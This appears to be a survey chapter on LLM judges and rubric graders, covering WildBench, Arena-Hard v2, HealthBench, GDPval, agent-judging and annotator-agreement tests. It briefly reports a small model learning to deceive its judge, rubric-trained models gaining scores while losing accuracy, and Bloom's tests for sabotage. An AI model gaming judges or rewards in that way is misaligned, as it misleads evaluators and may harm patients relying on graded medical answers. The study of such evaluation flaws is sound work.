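Each task has its own checklist of five to ten questions, which serves as a rubric. For the essay, the questions include whether it is longer than 1,200 words, contains the historical references and has a clear structure. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both contributed to the checklists, which should reduce the effect of any one model's biases, and people reviewed them. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, goes through the checklist before giving a verdict.

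WildBench has two scores. For WB-Score, the judge grades one answer at a time from 1 to 10. For WB-Reward, it compares the answer with those of three baseline models, and a model gets 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse, and −1 if much worse. The three baselines differ widely in strength because a strong baseline hides differences among weak models. Google's small models Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B were 9 points apart (on a scale from −100 to 100) when compared with GPT-4 Turbo, which beat both almost every time, but 24 points apart when compared with Llama 2 70B.

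To limit length bias, WildBench turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. The rule is simpler than a regression, and anyone can change the limit. It made almost no difference to the ranking, whose Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.978 without the rule and 0.974 with a limit of 500 characters. The checklists probably matter more, though the evidence is thin. Lin and colleagues report that leaving out the checklists lowered WB-Score's Pearson correlation with Arena's ratings from 0.925 to 0.905, but their main results give 0.940 for the complete method.

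WildBench's headline result is a Pearson correlation of 0.98 for WB-Reward on the leading models, against 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Only six models were compared, so the 95% interval around Arena-Hard's 0.91 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99, which is too wide to show which benchmark is better. On all 14 models with every score available, the Spearman correlations are nearly the same, at 0.978 for WB-Reward without the length rule and 0.965 for Arena-Hard. On these 14 models, the correlation for AlpacaEval's length-controlled version was 0.924, lower than the 0.960 for its raw win rate.

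The choice of prompts can still change how particular models rank. A version of Llama 3 8B trained on preferences scored 44.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 34.4%. The larger model scored higher on both Arena-Hard and WildBench. Lin and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval result partly to that benchmark's selection of tasks, since the small model kept up with the large one on requests for information and creative writing but not on coding and mathematics.

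WildBench also tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, found that the choice hardly affected the ranking, and recommends using just one. This seems to conflict with the large differences between judges on Arena-Hard. WildBench's checklists may explain the discrepancy, because they tell every judge what to look for, but nobody has tested that directly.

### Prompts and votes from the same site

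Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and its success is measured by how well it reproduces Chatbot Arena's ranking. The prompts are even more alike for the 98.6% figure, since LMArena notes that Arena-Hard and the site's category of hard prompts choose prompts in a similar way. A high correlation could therefore depend on the similarity between the two sets of prompts, which would be missing in other uses of the benchmark.

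Li and colleagues tested this by running BenchBuilder on WildChat. The resulting benchmark also separated models better and followed Chatbot Arena's ranking more closely than a benchmark of random WildChat prompts. A different team chose WildBench's tasks from WildChat by another method and still got a correlation of 0.978 with Chatbot Arena. A judge can evidently reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking without using prompts from Chatbot Arena.

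Both tests still use Chatbot Arena's votes as the reference, so they can't show whether the ranking would match the preferences of people who never visit the site, such as lawyers who use a model for contracts. WildChat's users may also resemble Arena's, because both groups tried free chatbots on the web. The shared source is an advantage for a developer who only wants to predict how a new model will do on Chatbot Arena, although developers can also train on data from the site.

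### Arena-Hard v2

By November 2024, o1-mini's score of 92% left little room for higher scores, and the baseline was more than a year and a half old. The second version followed in April 2025. Its main part has 500 new hard prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics according to Yorke, and uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini as the baseline. A separate part has 250 creative writing prompts and uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. A program could presumably check the answers to many of the mathematics prompts, but the benchmark gives the judge no reference solutions.

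The benchmark's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, but the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. Two scores on "Arena-Hard v2" may therefore come from different judges, with or without style control. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses GPT-4.1. It also shows that a small model can learn to get very high scores by deceiving the judge.

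To measure how much such choices matter, Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same 500 pairs of answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline o3-mini, several times at temperature 0. In three runs with identical settings, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, but on average 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome (win, tie or loss) from one run to the next. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 moved against it, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

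The unstable outcomes were mostly close calls. A repeat changed the outcome 43% of the time when the judge had been exactly balanced between the answers, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one. Even small changes in the total score can alter a model's rank on a leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored by the benchmark's own method against 27 other models, because several models had scores within about two points of each other.

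When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the score moved by only half a point, but 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than repetition alone would explain. When she asked for a verdict without reasoning, the judge became much more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between runs. It also declared ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's score dropped by 4 points. These instructions also left out the step in which the judge writes its own answer, so the lack of visible reasoning may not be the only cause.

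She also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges, in single runs from May 2026.

| Judge compared with GPT-4.1 | Kappa | Outcomes changed | Change in GPT-4.1 mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.435 | 38.3% | 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.549 | 35.0% | 4.0 points |

Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than Gemini did, but using Claude as the judge changed the score far more because its disagreements mostly went against GPT-4.1 mini. The kappas here give partial credit for near misses, and repeated runs of GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.763 with each other. A team that needed only the total score for these two models could have used Gemini in place of GPT-4.1, but the individual verdicts, which some teams might want as training data, would have been substantially different.

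Researchers still use Arena-Hard in 2026, often with changes. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents a preference training method, reports a plain win rate that counts ties as half and gives no extra weight to clear wins. *SPARD* (2026) uses the second version's creative writing prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and a different baseline, and cites the 98.6% correlation as support. That figure came from the first version's mostly technical prompts, with another judge and with style control applied to both of the rankings compared, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o ranks models on creative writing.

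Arena promised frequent updates in 2024, and BenchBuilder was supposed to make them easy. As of May 2026, however, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset had not changed since 1 May 2025. The baseline, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the best current models probably beat it on most prompts, just as o1-mini beat the first baseline. OpenAI will shut down the default judge, GPT-4.1, in January 2027.

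## Grading against experts' criteria: HealthBench and GDPval

In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge model picks the better of two answers and decides for itself what "better" means. That is too little guidance in a field such as medicine, where the judge may miss a dangerous mistake in a fluent answer. WildBench gave its judge a checklist for each task, but language models drafted the checklists. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench and GDPval, which rely on professionals' standards. For HealthBench, physicians listed what a good answer to each question should and should not contain, and a language model checks answers against their criteria. For GDPval, professionals compared models' work with that of a human colleague, and OpenAI built an automated grader to predict their verdicts.

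### How HealthBench adds up points

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. Each ends with a message from a member of the public or a health professional, which the tested model has to answer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the benchmark draws on 262 physicians from 60 countries and has about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as the grader and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score for a conversation is

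score = points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points available

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding into a joint despite treatment with clotting factor, and whose blood pressure is falling. One system's answer recommended fluids and more clotting factor but did not tell the clinician to call for help.

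| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives specific doses | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer gets −3 out of 25 possible points, a score of −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. That one sentence changes the total by 20 points, more than the rest of the advice combined. A judge in a pairwise comparison might have missed the omission and liked the answer for its detail.

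Evaluators handle negative scores in different ways. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to 0 before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure as averaging the scores and then limiting the average to between 0 and 1. For two answers that score −0.12 and 0.68, the first method gives an average of 0.34 and the second gives 0.28. The choice matters most on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations on which models often score near zero.

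### How well the grader matches physicians

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from 186 of the physicians. For each judgment, a physician decided whether an answer met one criterion, and usually two physicians judged the same case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with the physicians using macro F1. The F1 for "met" is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agree with, and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also marks "met". It is low if either proportion is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The physicians chose "met" in 77% of their judgments, so a grader that always returned "met" would match 77% of them. Its macro F1 would be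 only about 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. OpenAI concluded that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, and reported 55% to 75% agreement for both.

The physicians agreed only modestly with each other. Two physicians gave different verdicts on the same case about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.69 and a Cohen's kappa of about 0.38, given that 77% of verdicts were "met". GPT-4.1 therefore looks like a fair substitute for one physician, but a single physician's verdicts are a noisy standard. A smaller comparison in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, was less favourable to model graders. On 52 of the original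 conversations, agreement between model graders and physicians was 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians.

Disagreements on single criteria add up when the criteria are combined into a score. In the Japanese study, two physicians graded the same answers to 78 cases against the same criteria, and their scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average. Written criteria make grading more definite, but two experts can still read "explains the risks clearly" differently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained very little of the variation in verdicts. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations might raise agreement a little, but most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

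OpenAI's test also covers only part of the benchmark. The physicians judged answers on 34 consensus criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to a doctor, and these recur in many conversations. Most criteria apply to only one conversation each. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's questions and criteria, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were of this kind. The grader may grade these more accurately, because they often name a specific fact, but the 0.709 was measured only on consensus criteria.

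The level of the scores depends on the grader. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, used three graders on HealthBench. One gave uniformly higher scores than the other two, but the order of the main models stayed the same. On a Chinese medical benchmark with similar criteria, *ClinConsensus* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 graded all 11 models more strictly than a grader adjusted to match physicians.

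### HealthBench Professional and the scores of 2026

By November 2026, HealthBench scores no longer separated leading models very well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that ranks medical models, tested eight models on HealthBench and left the benchmark out of its index because their scores differed too little. The index instead uses HealthBench Professional, a successor that OpenAI released in 2026, with 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI raised the share of the hardest conversations to 3.5 times its natural level.

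At the benchmark's release, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched at the same time. Models had also beaten physicians on the original HealthBench. These results show that the models' answers contain more of what other physicians listed as desirable. They are weaker evidence that the models give better care, because a physician who writes a short answer to a colleague can miss many criteria without making a mistake.

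Length is a problem for rubrics too, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. InclusionMed, an index that combines HealthBench Professional with four other benchmarks, applies the adjustment to each of eight answers per case and then averages the 4,200 results for each model. On HealthBench Professional, the ten best models in the index all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. The highest overall score on the index in November was 49.1 out of 100, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

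### GDPval and blind comparison by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do paid work in many fields. It covers nine sectors that each produce over 5% of US GDP, and within them the 44 mainly digital occupations that account for the most wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished work, such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An average task takes a person about seven hours. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them.

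For the public tasks, another professional in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranked the work and gave reasons. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt against the human work. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons.

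The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Presentation also affected the verdicts. Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did well on accuracy. When the team gave GPT-5 detailed instructions to check its files for errors and bad formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

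GDPval, unlike HealthBench, gives its graders no written list of criteria. Professionals can therefore penalise faults that nobody predicted, but their verdicts don't record how serious a fault is, so a win rate counts all losses equally. To measure severity, the team showed other experts the cases that GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, and in 23% the expert preferred GPT-5's work to the human's.

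### GDPval's automated grader

Because human grading is slow, OpenAI also offers an automated grader based on GPT-5. It compares a model's work with the human work and declares a win, a loss or a tie, scored as 1, 0 and 0.5. For one comparison,

agreement = 1 − |human's verdict − grader's verdict|

Agreement is 0 when one rating is a win and the other a loss, and 0.5 when one is a win and the other a tie. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and a professional and 70.8% between two professionals.

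OpenAI describes the grader as within 5 points of human agreement, but this understates the gap, because a grader that tossed a coin between win and loss would get 50% on this measure, whatever the humans decided. The automated grader scores 15.7 points above that level and the professionals 20.8, so the grader's margin over chance is about three quarters of theirs. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report a chance-corrected figure because they considered kappa and similar measures less suited to ordered verdicts. However, Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered verdicts, and Haldar and Hockenmaier used it that way for MT-Bench.

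As on MT-Bench, agreement was highest where the difference in quality was easiest to see. Here, that was with the weaker models, such as GPT-4o, whose work beat the human work in only 12.5% of comparisons.

The grader agreed less with professionals on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers, which would make the grader least reliable for comparing OpenAI's best models with their competitors. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the agreement figures exclude. Some of these tasks required the internet, for example to find music, and three required the grader to run software in languages other than Python. The grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech, and it displayed some documents differently because it lacked their fonts. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider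 the grader a full substitute for professionals.

Some newer benchmarks of professional work use a judge only for what a program cannot check. InclusionMed includes two of them, PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench. PhysicianBench gives a model 100 tasks in a simulated system of patient records and checks 670 points. A program verifies whether the model placed the right orders and changed the right records, and a judge grades its reasoning and documentation against criteria. CHI-Bench divides the grading the same way for 75 administrative tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment. In both, a task counts as solved only if the work passes every check, so a high mark from the judge can't offset a failed program check.

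### Errors that the criteria don't cover

Specific criteria reduce the influence of a judge's taste and knowledge. Headings or a confident tone are unlikely to sway a grader that only has to decide whether an answer mentions giving fluids. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma (2026) that HealthBench scores react strongly when a sentence is turned into its opposite but much less when irrelevant text is added. Farrow and colleagues also compared general and specific rubrics on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. With a general rubric, weaker graders were much worse than stronger ones at telling the answers apart, but the gap narrowed when the criteria named the facts to check.

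A grader using a rubric can only penalise errors that the rubric's author thought of, or that break a general criterion the grader knows how to apply. Farrow and colleagues tested this by planting errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to 500 HealthBench questions. They used 13 types of error, including a wrong dose, an invented study and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. A second model inserted each error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

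The grader then scored the original and the altered answer separately against the same rubric. The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so 50% means the rubric can't detect the errors at all. The original scored higher 59.9% of the time on HealthBench and close to 50% on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per case, compared with more than eleven in the HealthBench sample. A benchmark that separates models better can therefore be worse at detecting a dangerous sentence.

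In HealthBench, the original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. The rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to send a patient to a doctor, because physicians expect such mistakes. They seldom covered wrong doses or thresholds, such as a wrong blood pressure target, though reviewers agreed that these errors are serious. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score essentially unchanged. Ties were also the most common result with two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, so the missing criteria were probably a bigger problem than the choice of grader.

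The planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. Still, a model that often gets doses wrong could evidently keep a high HealthBench score.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They added a criterion for each type of error, which caught 91% of the invented studies but also flagged many real ones, especially recent studies that the grader didn't recognize. On 380 pairs that had tied, they also had a model search the web for evidence on each claim. This caught roughly 78% of the planted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, though some of those flags may have been correct.

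Graders also make mistakes when the rubric does include the relevant criterion. Pan and colleagues (2026), cited by Farrow and colleagues, found that even leading models apply fixed rubrics poorly, especially when there is no well-defined correct answer. Rewording the criteria can reduce these mistakes but doesn't fix a rubric that lacks a needed criterion.

### Rubrics as a training reward

Developers can use the same kind of rubric to train a model. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. This kind of training works well for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and rubrics let developers extend it to questions without an answer key.

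Training on rubric scores raises HealthBench scores. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, that did this with rubrics written by language models. Some of the gain may be real, since it is useful for a model to learn to ask for missing information or to recommend urgent care. But neither the training nor the later test penalizes errors that the rubrics don't cover. Farrow and colleagues also cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who showed that training on rubric scores can make answers more complete but less factually accurate. HealthBench would reward the added completeness and could easily miss the new errors.

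HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria recur throughout the benchmark, which makes the test easier to learn. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one of these criteria with positive points. A model can therefore gain points on thousands of conversations by learning a few habits, and removing copies of the questions from its training data would not prevent this. A safer test would use rubrics by different authors and a measure of accuracy that was not used in training. InclusionMed includes a private benchmark of 312 diagnostic cases, in which a model gets credit only if its main diagnosis is correct and it makes no unsupported diagnostic claims.

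### Judges on hard agent tasks

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling software tools. A request to replace an employee's laptop might require one call to find the employee's record, another to check the stock and a third to place the order. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges grade such sequences of calls. They generated 3,808 tasks at three levels of difficulty, each with a verified correct sequence, and had five models attempt them. Six judges then gave marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for choosing the right tools, supplying the right information, putting the calls in order and covering the whole request.

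A program graded the same attempts by comparing them with the correct sequence. Verma and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how closely a judge's marks match the program's. Alignment doesn't measure agreement with people, although one person checked 120 hard tasks and agreed with the program on 92.7% of the marks. The table shows the lowest and highest alignment among the six judges for two of the models.

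| Model that attempted the tasks | Easy, correct sequence shown | Easy, not shown | Hard, correct sequence shown | Hard, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0–96.6% | 94.5–95.7% | 82.2–87.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 81.1–90.0% | 85.3–87.3% | 73.4–77.8% | 69.0–73.3% |

Alignment fell from easy to hard tasks for every judge and model, and about 1.5 times as fast when the judge didn't see the correct sequence. In that condition, large and small judges had nearly the same alignment on hard tasks. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that more capable judges can't overcome, but their prompt may explain part of the result, because it made full marks the default when the judge had no correct sequence. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the average mark from the program, so its alignment would fall as the models made more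 mistakes. When the team made half marks the default, alignment on hard tasks rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models but by at most 1 point for the other three. The similar results therefore don't prove that all six judges are equally good at finding mistakes.

Showing the correct sequence did not always help. It lowered the alignment of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points on average, apparently because they became too strict about attempts that differed from it. Gemini's alignment on medium and hard tasks was the same when the team showed it the sequence for a different task, so it seems to have made little use of the contents. Reference solutions had helped GPT-4 much more in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, but each question there has one final answer, while an agent can often complete a task in several ways.

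Rubrics helped in some cases. When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B and could see the correct sequence, a rubric with separate instructions for each of the four marks raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a free-form prompt. When another judge graded the much weaker SmolLM3, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard tasks, where a judge with a rubric must still work out which calls were necessary. Visible reasoning changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

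### Alignment tests scored by a judge

Developers also use judges to test for unwanted behaviour, such as sabotage or agreeing with a user's delusions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that generates such tests from a description of the behaviour. One model invents scenarios, a model plays the user and any tools in a conversation with the tested model, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations rated 7 or higher. The team rated 40 conversations by hand and compared their ratings with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ratings, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 conversations, the margin of error around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these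 two models' mistakes, which probably favoured them over the other nine. In a separate check, the team gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of these altered models from the normal versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. Both checks support using Bloom to compare models on behaviour that is easy to recognise in a transcript, but 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours are too few to show how accurate the judge is on any one behaviour.

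## How many human ratings a judge still needs

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader against 60,896 judgments by physicians, while Anthropic checked Bloom's judges against its own ratings of 40 conversations. Few evaluators can afford as many judgments as OpenAI used, and 40 conversations are too few to show much. The number of ratings evaluators need depends on whether they want to find out if a judge can replace a human rater, or to correct the scores of a judge they accept makes mistakes. The validation procedure from Norman and colleagues sets no minimum for either purpose.

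Even a simple agreement rate is uncertain when people have rated only a few items. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 points with 25 rated items, 8 points with 100 and 4 points with 400. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes a company project in which experts had rated as few as 25 samples per model.

Kappa is even less stable when one verdict is rare. Suppose two raters look for threats in 100 texts. Each finds three, two of which are the same, so their kappa is 0.66. If one rater changes one of the two shared labels to "no threat", kappa drops to 0.39. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns of such jumps in samples of 100 texts. In four of the studies it replicated, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and raw agreement between people exceeded 85% while Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45.

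### The Alternative Annotator Test

An agreement rate doesn't show how much agreement is enough, since people disagree with each other too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the human raters themselves as the standard. Their test needs at least three people who have rated the same items, and it has six steps:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining raters gave the same verdict as the judge, and what share gave the same verdict as the rater who was left out. For marks on a scale, use the distance between the marks instead.
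3. Count the items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the left-out rater did, and the items on which the left-out rater matched them at least as well as the judge did. Equal matches count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the human rater's share, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
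5. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose a judge matches the other raters better than Anna does on 10 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Counting ties, the judge's share is 85% and Anna's is 90%. If Anna is an expert, the allowance reduces her share to 70%, and the judge's lead of 15 points is unlikely to be chance (t = 3.0). If she is a crowd-worker, the allowance reduces her share to 80%, and the judge's lead of 5 points could be chance (t = 1.0). With no allowance, the judge would be behind. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the evaluator has to decide how much worse is acceptable for the price.

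Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and small open models from Meta and Mistral. The two open models couldn't process images, so they were tested on only eight of the datasets. The table gives the results for prompts without examples.

| Task | Raters | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd-workers | 6 of 6 |
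| Opinions about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd-workers | 5 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | Crowd-workers | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd-workers | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
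| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench comparisons | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Judges passed in 25 of the 56 cases, but in only 2 of the 18 where the raters were experts, despite the larger allowance. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. In repeated tests with three raters and 100 items, adding four rated examples to the prompt let two of the models pass on SummEval. No judge passed on MT-Bench with any of the prompts tested.

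MT-Bench is the source of the best-known evidence that judges can replace people, but GPT-4o did not come close enough to the individual raters there when the test left each of them out. Its raw agreement looks adequate because it matched the raters' majority verdict 68% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 66% of the time, but each rater also contributes to that majority. Each item had only about two raters on average, so leaving one out usually left a single person's verdict as the standard. Calderon and colleagues point out that judges tend to fail when the remaining raters are inconsistent, and they regard this as useful because it can expose unclear instructions or a very subjective task.

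A pass applies only to the criterion tested. In the skin lesion data, every model passed on features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, all six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria.

Fifty to 100 items are often enough to test a judge. With the allowance of 0.2, most of the best judges that could pass did so before 100 items, and half did so before 50. With an allowance of 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150. More items didn't help on MT-Bench.

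Calderon and colleagues also propose a score for comparing judges, which is the judge's share from the third step averaged over all raters. On most datasets, the judge with the highest score is also the best by accuracy or correlation. On SummEval, however, Mistral's model scored highest, at 0.62, although its marks had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human marks, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of marks. When most summaries deserve the same mark, a judge can often match people without telling good summaries from bad ones.

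### The human-likeness test in Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, tested whether a judge stands out when it joins a group of human raters. Three experts rated each of 1,994 answers to factual questions, comparing it with a correct reference answer and giving it 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 language models rated the same answers.

A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 of the 54 reached it. Correlation ignores a constant error, though. In an illustration by Han and colleagues, a judge that marks every answer 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. The second step therefore uses kappa:

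z = (judge's average kappa with the experts − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

A judge with a z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and 23 of the 36 qualified. Another four scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the experts more than the experts typically agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" and say this could reflect either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of difficult answers. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would also score above 1, but Calderon and colleagues' test would simply pass it.

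The cut-off of 1 is a weak point because the standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of the three experts. The published results imply a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a judge had to be within about 0.02 of the human average to count as human-like. Almost no judge would have qualified if the three kappas had been nearly equal, and worse judges would have qualified if they had varied more. The human average is also unclear. Han and colleagues give it as 0.801, but their z-scores correspond to about 0.78. Only five judges had a kappa above 0.801.

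These judges did much better than the judges on MT-Bench, largely because the task was easier to define. The experts, who were given a reference answer, agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.80, compared with less than 0.5 among MT-Bench raters. A judge that passes has shown that it can compare an answer with a known solution, which is weak evidence of how well it would grade answers to open-ended requests.

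### Raters who share few items

Both tests need the same people to rate the same items, but in many projects each rater does a few items and leaves. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Alternative Annotator Test for such projects. Of the paper's 20 datasets, 11 didn't meet the original test's requirements. All three researchers who created the original test also worked on the new one.

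The new test needs at least three human ratings per item but doesn't use the raters' identities. Many times over, a program draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if alpha is 0.5 for the human ratings alone, it must stay above about 0.45 when the judge's ratings are included.

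Judges prompted to reason step by step passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The rate rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best result from five kinds of prompt. The higher rate is somewhat inflated, because five attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough, as in the earlier study. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a judge to match.

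Some projects have too few items rated by more than one person even for this test. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, collected 4,270 human comparisons, but only 154 of the pairs had more than one rater. Its judge matched the human choice in 72.4% of the 2,990 cases in which the person had a preference, and a sample that large makes the figure precise to within 2 points. *ReFigBench* also reports that the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but the rate of agreement between people comes from the 154 pairs, so its margin of error is at least 7 points.

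A statistical model can estimate each rater's typical mistakes from incomplete data, though it also needs several raters. *BayesJudge* (2026) tried this on ratings of summaries. With one expert and one crowd-worker, their estimated error patterns were barely distinguishable.

### When more than one rating is right

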